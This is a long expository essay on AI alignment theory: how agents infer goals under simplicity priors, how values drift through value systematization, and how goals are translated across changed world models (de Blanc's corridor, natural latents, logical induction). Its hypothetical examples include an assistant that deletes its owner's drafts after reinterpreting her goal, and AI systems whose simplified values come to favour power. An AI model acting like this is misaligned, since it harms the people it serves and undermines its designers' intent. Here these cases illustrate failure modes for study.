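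If a planner and reward function fit someone's behaviour, so does the reversed planner with the negated reward function, because the two reversals cancel. Reversing both adds only a few bits to the description, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

The proof assumes a language in which these conversions are short. In a contrived language, a single 0 could stand for the explanation we would endorse, and every other explanation could be extremely long.

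The theorem also doesn't show that the explanation we would endorse is much longer than the ones in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that a realistic pair has to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair has to include such details, while the pairs in the table only need the resulting behaviour. The conjecture seems plausible, and the difference in length wouldn't have to be large to matter. Under the halving rule, an explanation 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth of its probability.

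Penalising running time doesn't solve the problem either. The planner that doesn't use its reward function takes barely longer to run than the policy itself. The planner in the first row seems slower, because it has to run the policy once for every action it compares. But if it can read the reward function's source code, it can find the policy there and run it just once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around this by using the first pair in half of all situations and the second in the rest.

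Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The observer can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. People often agree on when someone is being irrational, so they probably share some assumptions of this kind.

One could try to infer a person's goals by making an assumption about what happens inside them. If Alice runs a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want money. If the program instead estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to lose. But this inference works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

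### When the search finds another goal

The theorem is about the shortest descriptions that exist, but a real agent has to choose among those it has found. Suppose an assistant sees that its owner, Nora, works late every evening. Each pair below fits everything she does. The figures are invented.

| Day | Shortest pair found so far | Length | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora wants to finish her book but underestimates how long chapters take | 5,200 bits | Helps with the book |
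| 20 | Nora wants to avoid going home and plans well | 5,185 bits | Finds her reasons to stay out |
| 50 | Nora wants the book to fail but chooses badly | 5,180 bits | Deletes her drafts |
| 90 | The first pair, with a shorter account of her poor estimates | 5,160 bits | Helps with the book again |

Nora hasn't changed. All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so watching her more closely wouldn't have prevented the mistakes. The assistant may also keep searching after day 90, and if it finds an even shorter pair in which Nora wants nothing, it will have no reason to help her.

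Here, saving one bit can replace the goal completely, whereas with the two projects it would have shifted only some of the agent's time from one to the other.

The assistant could average over the pairs instead of choosing the shortest, but that may not make the change gradual. Suppose it is considering only R and −R, and gives R a probability of q. Its average reward function is then

$$qR + (1-q)(-R) = (2q-1)R$$

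If the description of R is one bit shorter, the halving rule gives q = 2/3 and an average of R/3. If it is one bit longer, the average is −R/3. The factor of 1/3 doesn't affect any choice, so an agent with no other concerns acts as if it were certain of R in the first case and certain of −R in the second.

### Counting every goal a thing might have

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) averages over goals in a more general way. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. To apply it to a purely physical world, we need to know which objects have preferences and what those preferences are.

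Oesterheld's worlds are cellular automata, in which every cell has a state and a fixed rule determines the next state of the whole world. Any arrangement of states on a finite set of cells is a structure, and each structure might have preferences. A utility function u gives a number to the world's entire history. The probability that u is the goal of structure x comes from Bayes' theorem:

$$P(u\mid x) = \frac{P(x\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(x)}$$

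P(x | u) is the probability that a roughly rational being would choose x in order to maximise u. P(u) is how plausible u is as a goal before anyone looks at x, and for this Oesterheld suggests Solomonoff's universal distribution. The welfare of x in a history h is then

$$W(x) = \sum_u P(u\mid x)\,u(h)$$

and the total to maximise is the welfare of all structures that ever exist.

The weights therefore depend on complexity. If two utility functions explain a structure equally well, finding a shorter description of one shifts weight from the other to it, as with the two projects.

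In Oesterheld's view, the weighted sum is a structure's actual welfare. There is no true preference beyond the structure itself that these probabilities might be wrong about. The weights are constant under a fixed prior, but an agent that has to estimate them will keep revising its estimate of what is good for each structure.

P(x | u) assumes rough rationality, so it excludes planners that always do the opposite of what they want. Rough rationality is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. But the formula may give a lot of weight to the goal of being exactly the structure that x is. Oesterheld expects the prior to penalise such goals for their complexity, but the penalty may be too small, because any good explanation of x also yields a description of x. If P(x | u) is computable, describing x takes at most a constant number of bits more than describing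 u and then picking out x from the structures that suit u.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula is incomputable, that its sums may diverge, and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Because the formula is incomputable, it is hard to check whether they do.

### Agents that simplify their own values

An agent may also look for a simpler explanation of its own values and then adopt that explanation as its goal. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) gives that name to the process of an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they began to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

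Ngo's clearest example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. In milder cases, several concerns about harm to nature become a commitment to environmentalism, or a child's desire to win games becomes a desire for large achievements, though people rarely simplify their taste in food this way.

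According to Ngo, such an agent balances simplicity against conservatism, which means preserving its existing values. Suppose it has ten values, each with a 50-bit description, and then finds an 80-bit principle that reproduces nine of them exactly. Replacing those nine with the principle and keeping the tenth as an exception reduces the total from 500 bits to 130 without changing any choice. But the exception now takes up 38% of the description, up from 10%. If the agent drops it to save another 50 bits, it loses something it cared about. Ngo points out that once an agent has systematized most of its values, any that remain look disproportionately complex, so the agent may later discard them.

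The result can also depend on the order in which the agent finds the principles. If it adopts a principle and drops the values that don't fit, it will judge the next principle only by the values that remain.

Ngo worries about advanced AI systems that simplify their values. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. The change isn't necessarily bad, since a system that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents. Ngo expects early advanced systems to be more conservative about their values than people are, partly because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more.

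One commenter asks why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value a simpler W. If W always leads to the same choices, the rewrite doesn't change what the agent does, and if W sometimes leads to different ones, the agent loses something it values. The agent could instead use W to make quick decisions and still check the results against X, Y and Z.

Ngo replies that the old values may not determine what to do. Someone may think it right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever, wrong to stop it by pushing a person onto the track, and irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. These judgements conflict, and a simpler principle would resolve the conflict. Another commenter asks why someone with these intuitions shouldn't just follow whichever feels stronger at the time. Ngo's reply gives an agent a reason to resolve conflicts between its values, but not to give up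 values that don't conflict.

Whether a simpler set of values is also a better one may depend on whether there are moral truths. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* compares simple moral theories to the explanation that two students who handed in identical essays wrote them together. If ten kinds of act could each be wrong or permissible independently, there would be 1,024 possible combinations. If a single feature made acts wrong, and there were 20 candidates for it, there would be at most 20. Assuming all the possibilities within each theory are equally likely, a combination that fits the single-feature theory is about 50 times as likely under that theory as it would be if the kinds of act were independent. This can justify rejecting a few intuitions that don't fit the simpler theory, if we think our intuitions are often wrong.

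The argument works only if there are moral facts for the theory to describe. Zhao thinks that without them, we may not be justified in giving up intuitions for simplicity. The same doubt applies to an artificial agent that simplifies its goal. If the goal was meant to capture something else, such as what its designers wanted, a simpler version might be a better guess. Otherwise, a shorter description is no evidence that the dropped values were mistakes.

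Ngo adds that a goal's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. Doing what God wants is a simple goal for someone whose model of the world includes God, but a strange one for someone whose model doesn't. So when an agent improves its model, different values may become simple.

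## Translating a goal when the world model is replaced

Someone who stops believing in God can still remember wanting to do what God wants, but that goal no longer refers to anything in their model of the world. De Blanc describes an agent that tries to maintain a temperature and is in a similar position when its new physics doesn't mention atoms. The agent has to translate its goal into the terms of the new model before it can act on that goal, and the translation may change what the agent values.

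An agent like AIXI, whose goal refers only to its own perceptions, can avoid translating its goal because the set of possible perceptions stays the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc objects that a reward signal only stands in for the effects the agent's builders care about, so the agent may learn to manipulate the signal instead of producing those effects.

### A map from new states to old ones

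De Blanc proposes that programmers write down a model they understand, assign utilities to its states by hand, and let a fixed procedure translate those utilities when the model is replaced. Call the programmers' model O₀ and its replacement O₁. Each has a finite number of hidden states, and both use the same actions and observations. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a state that depends on that action and the previous state, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. Both the change of state and the observation can involve chance.

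The translation is a map φ that assigns each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states r that it maps to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \varphi(r\mid s)\,U_0(r)$$

If s maps to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, then s is worth 7.

De Blanc sets three requirements for the map between the old model and the new one. The map must depend only on the structure of the two models, so renaming the states makes no difference. If the models have exactly the same structure, the map must match their states one to one and preserve that structure. If they have nearly the same structure, the map must come close to such a match. The third requirement matters most in practice, because two good models of the same world should resemble each other.

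To find φ, the procedure also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse. To test the pair, the agent translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same test should work starting from the old model, and each model should predict the right observations for states translated from the other.

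De Blanc measures the disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q). This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow the distribution P with a code designed for Q. If P is certain of an outcome to which Q gives a probability of 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits. The best maps minimise the total over all starting states, all actions and both directions:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

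Here Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action x, and A contains the probabilities of each observation in each state. (The formula that de Blanc prints has an extra map in each of the two observation terms. The version above follows his verbal description instead.)

### The corridor with an extra place

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and if it tries to step past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks the agent should obviously still go to the right end. A much weaker case could be made for the place next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

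He searched for the maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and makes small improvements until it can find no more. The first two columns below give the best result of ten runs. The third shows the translated goal, and the last shows what would have happened if the agent had valued the second place instead.

| New place | Old place it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
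|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is unchanged, but the goal of standing in the second place now also gives value to standing in the middle. This can change what the agent does. Suppose the second place is draughty, which reduces the value of standing there by 0.6. In the old model the agent would still have stood there, for a net value of 0.4, because everywhere else was worth nothing. In the new model it goes to the middle, which is worth 0.503.

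The maps also give poor predictions in the middle of the corridor. An agent that steps right from the middle place in the new model is certain to reach the fourth place, but the prediction that goes through the old model gives that place a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 on the fifth and 0.14 on the third. This prediction adds about 1.5 bits to the total. De Blanc's remark that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it holds for the ends of the corridor but not for the middle. The middle place comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as the second or fourth place.

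The program found several local optima, so the result depended on where the search started and how long it ran. An agent that used this method could change its goal just by searching longer. A better pair of maps might give the middle place a value of 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.503, even though neither the models nor the original utilities had changed.

Even an unlimited search wouldn't always find a single best way to match the old model to the new one. For example, an agent might live in a circular corridor of twelve identical places, where it can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and value the place where it started. If the new model has the same structure, there are twelve equally good ways to match the places, one for each rotation. The requirement to match them one to one then conflicts with the requirement to use only structure, because the structure gives no basis for choosing among the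 twelve.

But an agent will often know more than the structure of its two models, because the evidence that led it to replace the old one usually includes some information about how the two fit together. If it learned about the fifth place by finding a hidden alcove just before the right end, it knows without guessing which place is new. Likewise, a physicist who adopts quantum mechanics learns how atoms arise from it.

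De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It covers only models with finitely many states. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, or if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, since they seem to manage it.

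### Agents that never change their ontology

In an online discussion of ontological crises, one commenter objected that some agents can't have one. If designers specify an agent's prior probabilities and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent can't leave that ontology. It either becomes more and more confused or models its new observations using the parts of that ontology, and in both cases its utility function still applies as before.

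An agent that could only conceive of four-place corridors would become confused in a longer one. After three steps from the left end, it would expect to be at the right end, but it would see neither end, which is impossible under its model. An agent with a richer prior might do better. If it could conceive of any arrangement of classical particles, it could explain quantum experiments by supposing that a huge classical computer was simulating them. Its goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature would still be well defined, but it might now refer to the particles of the imagined computer, and the agent might lose interest in the room its designers had in mind.

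The objection is correct, but it leaves a different problem. The agent always knows what its goal requires, but the goal may no longer mean what the designers intended. A single ontology doesn't prevent reweighting either. An agent whose ontology contains every possible program never has to replace it, but can still reweight its contents by finding shorter programs.

Another way to avoid the crisis is to state the goal in terms that don't depend on fundamental physics. Researchers who study agents embedded in their worlds have pointed out that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain tables, chairs and other people. People still valued their friends after the discovery of quantum mechanics because nobody had defined a friend as an arrangement of classical atoms. On this view, de Blanc's agent faced the crisis because its designers defined temperature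 by the movement of atoms rather than by, say, thermometer readings or whether people feel cold.

This seems right for low-level changes. But the same researchers say they also want to know what happens to values when the high level changes, as it does for the person who stops believing in God. The corridor is also an example of a high-level change, because places where one can stand are already high-level things.

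### When one kind becomes two

Translating a goal into a new world model can preserve the goal but change how much weight it gives to different things. Suppose an agent divides a conservation budget equally among the species in a pond: a frog, a newt and a toad. Each gets a third. A geneticist then shows that the frogs belong to two species that look alike. The agent now counts four species and gives each a quarter, so the frogs' share rises from a third to a half, even though the animals in the pond are the same.

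The agent could instead split the old frog's third between the two new species, giving each a sixth. This better fits the aim of leaving priorities alone, but the first answer better fits the instruction to treat species equally. Merging kinds has the opposite effect. If the newt and the toad turned out to be two stages in the life of one species, a strict count would cut their joint share from two thirds to a half.

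De Blanc's averaging doesn't cause double counting in the corridor, because the agent stands in only one place at a time. If one valued place turned out to be two, the agent could stand in either but couldn't collect the value of both. Double counting arises for goals that add up the value of many things that exist together, such as species, people or worlds.

Under the halving rule, the result depends on how many bits it takes to tell the two new species apart. Suppose the shortest known description of the frog takes 20 bits. If the agent describes each new species as "the frog" plus one bit to say which, each description takes 21 bits, so each species has half the old weight and the total is unchanged. If each species gets a separate 20-bit description, the total doubles. If the new biology allows an 18-bit description of each, the total is eight times what it was.

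A new ontology usually comes with new vocabulary, which can change the length of every description. Suppose an agent's old model has 1,024 basic terms, so each takes 10 bits to specify, and its new model has 4,096, which take 12 bits each. The agent then measures three items in both vocabularies:

| Item | In the old terms | In the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 terms, 30 bits | 3 terms, 36 bits |
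| B | 4 terms, 40 bits | 2 terms, 24 bits |
| C | 5 terms, 50 bits | 5 terms, 60 bits |

Item B gains the most weight because the new model can describe it in fewer terms. Its weight rises from about a thousandth of A's to 4,096 times A's. The ratio of A's weight to C's also rises, from about a million to one to about 17 million to one, although the agent describes both in as many terms as before. Each term now takes two more bits, so C, which has the longer description, loses more weight than A.

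The agent can prevent part of this by keeping its language fixed, so that the new ontology only supplies shorter programs. But these programs will rarely save the same number of bits on every item, so the ratios will still change.

### Pointing at something hidden

Several researchers have looked for things that a goal could refer to and that any good model of the world would contain. One difficulty is that people care about many things they never observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The pictures probably won't show the genocide unless the AI already knows that it matters, so the person will rank that world about as high as one without the genocide, even though they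 would much prefer the world without it.

Wentworth argues in his essay that human values are a function of humans' "latent variables". These are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin or another person's happiness. This makes a goal hard to translate, because a person's latent variable may not match anything in the AI's model, or anything in the world. People also want the thing itself to go well, not just their estimate of it, even though they may never have worked out the variable's value and their observations may not determine it.

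Even if an AI's model contained a variable that matched happiness perfectly, someone would still have to identify it among a billion others and attach the goal to it.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a match must exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for everything that connects the two parts. Once you know the latent variable, in other words, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other:

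$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. A further condition, redundancy, requires that either part alone is enough to work out the latent variable:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that satisfies both is a natural latent. Temperature is an example, at least approximately. When a gas in a closed container has reached equilibrium, you can find its temperature by precisely measuring either of two small regions. Once you know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the particles in one region give you almost no information about those in the other.

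The main theorem is that Alice can be certain that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" direction holds because Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so it must determine anything they have in common. That includes Alice's variable, since she can read it from either part.

For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once you know X₁, learning X₂ can't tell you anything more about X₁. He could also use X₂. So if Alice's variable has to be recoverable from anything Bob might choose, it has to be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

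The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches, and seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the result of the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result, on average.

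If the quantum model makes the same predictions as the classical one about two regions of gas, and explains the whole connection between the regions, then it must contain enough information to recover the temperature, even if atoms don't appear in it. The goal of de Blanc's agent can then refer to the same quantity as before. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents in the same way, to check that a concept will carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet.

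The guarantee requires the two models to agree about the relevant observations, but agents often replace a model because it predicted badly. The two corridor models, for example, disagree about what the agent will see after three steps from the left end. The theorem doesn't require agreement about everything, so it can still apply to parts of the world that the old model got right.

Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that both parts of the world share perfectly, and the parts have to be independent once you know it. Something that leaves a trace in only one part can't qualify. A goal about a thought that somebody never expressed would therefore have no guarantee of surviving a change of model, though it might still survive a particular one.

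The average error can be misleading too. In the coin example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. An agent that benefited from such cases could seek them out, and the translation would then be unreliable in the cases where the agent used it.

Finally, under the theorem, Bob's variable determines Alice's, but computing one from the other may take too long to be practical. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents. A goal that refers to the same quantity in both models may also give it a different weight. If temperature takes 40 bits to describe in the old model and 50 in the new one, an agent that measures description lengths in each model's own terms divides temperature's weight by 2^10, or 1,024.

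### Condensation

A natural latent is a single quantity, whereas most goals involve many concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is about how to divide a whole body of information into concepts. Demski (2025) points out in *Condensation*, a review of the theory, that the shortest program for some data may be an incomprehensible mess rather than an elegant scientific theory, because a compressor only has to make the total as short as possible. An agent that replaced its model with a shorter one of this kind might find that no separate part of the new model corresponded to anything the agent valued.

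Condensation minimises the information someone must fetch to answer questions. Demski imagines an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it is needed for. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with any of those labels. The score is the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch, and lower is better.

Suppose questions about fluids need 60 pages of their own, questions about animal populations need 50, and both need the same 40 pages on differential equations. If each subject's notebook includes a copy of those 40 pages, the clerk fetches 190 pages for a visitor who asks about both subjects. If the 40 pages are in a separate notebook, the clerk fetches 150. For a visitor who asks about only one subject, the number is the same either way. The score is therefore better when shared material is kept in one separate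 notebook and the rest stays in the notebook for its subject.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives each concept a "scope", the set of things it is about. In a list of three words, the concept "the topic is animals" might apply to the whole list, while "the second word is *dog*" applies only to the second word. The concepts that apply to a word must be enough to reconstruct it. A representation that kept only the topic would be invalid, because it couldn't distinguish *cat* from *dog*.

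Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same information almost perfectly by this measure, their concepts approximately correspond. A goal that refers to one of these concepts would then have a counterpart in any other well-organised model of the same information. The result covers many concepts at once, both broad and narrow, whereas a natural latent gives only one.

But Demski notes that some data can't be organised perfectly, even approximately, and that the theory ignores the computation the clerks need to follow instructions, however long. An agent with limited time might not find the best arrangement or be able to use it. As with compression, its concepts could keep changing as it found better ones.

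Old and new concepts may also correspond only loosely. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers a random walk, in which a number goes up or down by chance at every step. One person might summarise the walk by recording its value at the halfway point, then at a point within each half, and so on. Another might choose different points. Eisenstat expects each value in one set of records to be roughly predictable from a few values in the other, but doesn't expect the two sets to match one to one. A goal that referred to one old value would then have to refer to several new ones, much as the second place in the corridor spread to the middle.

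Eisenstat can prove a one-to-one match under stronger conditions, but says the theory needs less artificial examples of data that meet them. In his main example so far, each observation is the sum of the rolls of several biased dice. So we don't yet know whether the things people value would appear as separate concepts.

### Keeping the old ratios

An agent could also preserve its old weights directly, by adopting a rule for when its picture of the world grows. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) develops such a rule for probabilities. In ordinary Bayesian learning, when a possibility is ruled out, its probability goes to the others in proportion to what they already had. But people also become aware of possibilities they had never considered. Columbus presumably allowed for reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not for finding a new continent.

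In Karni and Vierø's model, a state assigns a consequence to every available act, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, including the original four. If it discovers a third act instead, each original state splits into two, making eight.

They prove that, under their assumptions, the old states keep their relative probabilities. Suppose two states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the agent discovers new consequences and gives the new states a total probability of 0.2. The old probabilities shrink to 0.48 and 0.24, still a ratio of two to one. The agent also keeps its attitudes to gambles among the old consequences, and its new utility function only adds values for the new ones.

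When an old state splits, the probabilities of its parts add up to the probability of the whole. A state with probability 0.6 might become two with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. Karni and Vierø contrast this with a model by Ahn and Ergin, in which the parts can add up to more or less than the whole. That resembles the double counting of the frogs.

The same rule could apply to weights that express care. The frog, the newt and the toad would each keep a third of the weight, and the two new species of frog would share the frog's third. This would prevent double counting, but it wouldn't determine how the two species should divide their share. Karni and Vierø's theory also doesn't determine how much probability a newly discovered possibility should get. They answer that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where the original probabilities come from either. This is fair for a theory of belief,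 but it leaves much of a goal unspecified. An agent that discovered a new kind of mind could keep the ratios among all the old kinds and still give the new one 99% of the total weight.

The ratios also stay fixed only because Karni and Vierø assume that preferences among the old options survive the discovery. An agent can adopt this as a rule, but it doesn't have to, and sometimes it has good reason not to. In Panama, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that the mosquitoes that bred there carried yellow fever. Learning this added a new possibility, but it also gave the doctors evidence about why their patients had been falling ill. Such evidence can change the ratios between old possibilities through ordinary updating.

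For an agent that weights things by their simplicity, the rule conflicts with its goal. Under the new vocabulary in the example above, item B should have 4,096 times the weight of A, but keeping the old ratio would give it about a thousandth of A's weight. If the agent keeps the old ratio instead of following the new description lengths, its weights depend on which model it happened to have first.

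## Treating the weights as fixed quantities not yet known

An agent doesn't have to choose between keeping its old ratios and obeying every new description. It can treat each weight as a fixed number that it doesn't know yet, based either on true Kolmogorov complexity or on a stated computing budget. Finding a shorter program then changes only the agent's estimate. Instead of plugging in its shortest known description, the agent averages over the lengths it considers possible:

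$$\bar w(i) = \sum_k P(K(i)=k)\,2^{-k}$$

Here P(K(i) = k) is the probability the agent gives to k being the true length. If the goal specifies a budget, the time-bounded complexity Kᵗ replaces K.

Suppose the agent has a 40-bit description of project A and is sure no shorter one exists. Its best description of project B takes 43 bits, but it thinks there is a 30% chance that a 35-bit description exists and a 70% chance that 43 bits is the minimum. In units of 2⁻⁴³, A's weight is 8, and B's expected weight is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 256 = 77.5, so B already counts almost ten times as much as A. With plug-in weights, A would count eight times as much as B.

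Even a small chance that the 35-bit description exists can reverse the order of the two projects. If p is the probability that it exists, the projects count equally when (1 − p) + 256p = 8, which gives p = 7/255, or about 2.7%.

The agent needs sensible probabilities for this calculation, but ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about the length of the shortest program.

### Prices on unproved sentences

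Logical induction, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves new theorems, and the reasoner posts a price at which it will buy or sell shares in each sentence. The traders are programs that place orders based on these prices. The prices must be set so that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

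This condition keeps related prices consistent long before anyone knows the answers. Exactly one of the sentences "B has a 35-bit description" and "B has no 35-bit description" is true. If their prices total $1.10, a trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.10 altogether, and later pay out exactly $1. A trader that could do this for infinitely many projects would make unlimited profits, so the reasoner's prices for such pairs must approach a total of $1.

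The condition also makes prices follow frequencies. Suppose the agent considers an endless series of projects like B, and 30% of them have a 35-bit description under a fixed computing budget. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 0.3 if no efficient method can identify those projects in advance. An agent's estimate of 30% for B could therefore come from its record with similar projects.

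Weights are numbers, not sentences, so the agent also needs estimates of numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that the agent's theory proves to have exactly one value. "The weight of B" qualifies, even if the agent has no idea what the value is. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expectation on day n is an average of prices:

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”})$$

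where ℙₙ is the price on day n. To apply this to B, divide all the weights by 2⁻³⁵, so that a 35-bit description has a weight of 1. If the prices reflect a 30% chance, the formula gives 0.475 on day 4, when it uses only four steps, and 0.3028 on day 1,000. The exact value is 0.3027, which is the same as 77.5 units of 2⁻⁴³.

Without that division, the formula would give weights of 2⁻⁴⁰ and 2⁻⁴³ the same expectation for about the first trillion days, because on day n it can't distinguish between positive values of 1/n or less.

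Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies the condition. Each day, it simulates a growing collection of traders and searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The researchers call it impractical because it uses computing power so inefficiently. It also doesn't select what to think about, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to search before choosing.

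### Expecting no change on average

For weights, the most useful results concern what a reasoner expects its own later estimates to be. Theorem 4.12.1 covers an endless sequence of logically uncertain variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which a program can write down efficiently. A function f picks a later day for each day n, such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X_n) \eqsim_n \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X_n)\text{”}\big)$$

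where the symbol between the two sides means that their difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The left side is today's estimate of the variable. The right side is today's estimate of what the estimate will be on day f(n). Theorem 4.12.2 is the same result for the probability of a sentence φₙ:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \eqsim_n \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\text{”}\big)$$

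This should hold because, if the reasoner kept pricing sentences below what they would predictably cost later, a trader in the market could buy early, sell late and make unlimited profits.

Plug-in weights don't have this property, because they can only rise. The agent may know this and still give B a weight of 1.

Suppose the agent assigns a 30% probability to the existence of the 35-bit description of B, and is about to run a search that has an even chance of finding the description if it exists. The search has a 15% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the probability that the description exists falls to 0.15/0.85, or about 17.6%.

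| | Before the search | If it succeeds (15%) | If it fails (85%) | Average after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's plug-in weight | 1 | 256 | 1 | 39.25 |
| B's expected weight | 77.5 | 256 | 46 | 77.5 |
| A's share, calculated from expected weights | 9.4% | 3.0% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| A's expected share | 63.1% | 3.0% | 73.7% | 63.1% |

B's expected weight can go up or down, but on average it stays the same. The agent now learns something from the failed search, whereas the search leaves the plug-in weight unchanged.

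The third row shows that the agent's behaviour can still drift predictably. If it divides its time in proportion to the expected weights, A gets 9.4% before the search and an average of 13.0% afterwards. This happens because the average ratio of the weights can change even when the average of each weight stays the same. Anyone testing the agent for predictable change therefore has to know which quantity is supposed to stay the same.

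The agent could instead calculate A's share under each possibility and average the results, as in the last row. This average doesn't drift, but A's share of the time is now 63.1% instead of 9.4%, and B overtakes A only if the chance of a 35-bit description is above about 45%, instead of 2.7%. Both methods treat the true lengths as fixed and unknown, but they differ in whether the goal multiplies benefits by raw weights or divides a fixed amount of effort into shares.

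The table assumes that the agent's probabilities are already reliable. The theorems guarantee this only in the long run and for whole sequences, not for one pair of projects on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the reasoner would still satisfy their condition. They also say that the known bounds on how quickly it learns are poor.

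Small errors can also matter a lot. The theorems show that the difference between two estimates shrinks towards zero, but an agent comparing projects needs their ratio to be accurate. If the 30% in the example is wrong by three percentage points, B's expected weight changes by 7.65 units, almost as much as A's entire weight.

### Small chances of large savings

Averaging raw weights gives unlikely discoveries enormous influence. A probability q that a description can be shortened by s bits adds about q × 2ˢ times the plug-in weight to the average. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 40 bits makes an item count about 1.1 million times as much, even though the agent is almost certain that the saving doesn't exist.

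This needn't happen if large savings are rare enough. The true weights of all strings add up to at most 1, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so the average weight of an n-bit string is at most 2⁻ⁿ. An agent that was certain such a string came from fair coin flips could therefore give it no more expected weight than it would get from an n-bit description.

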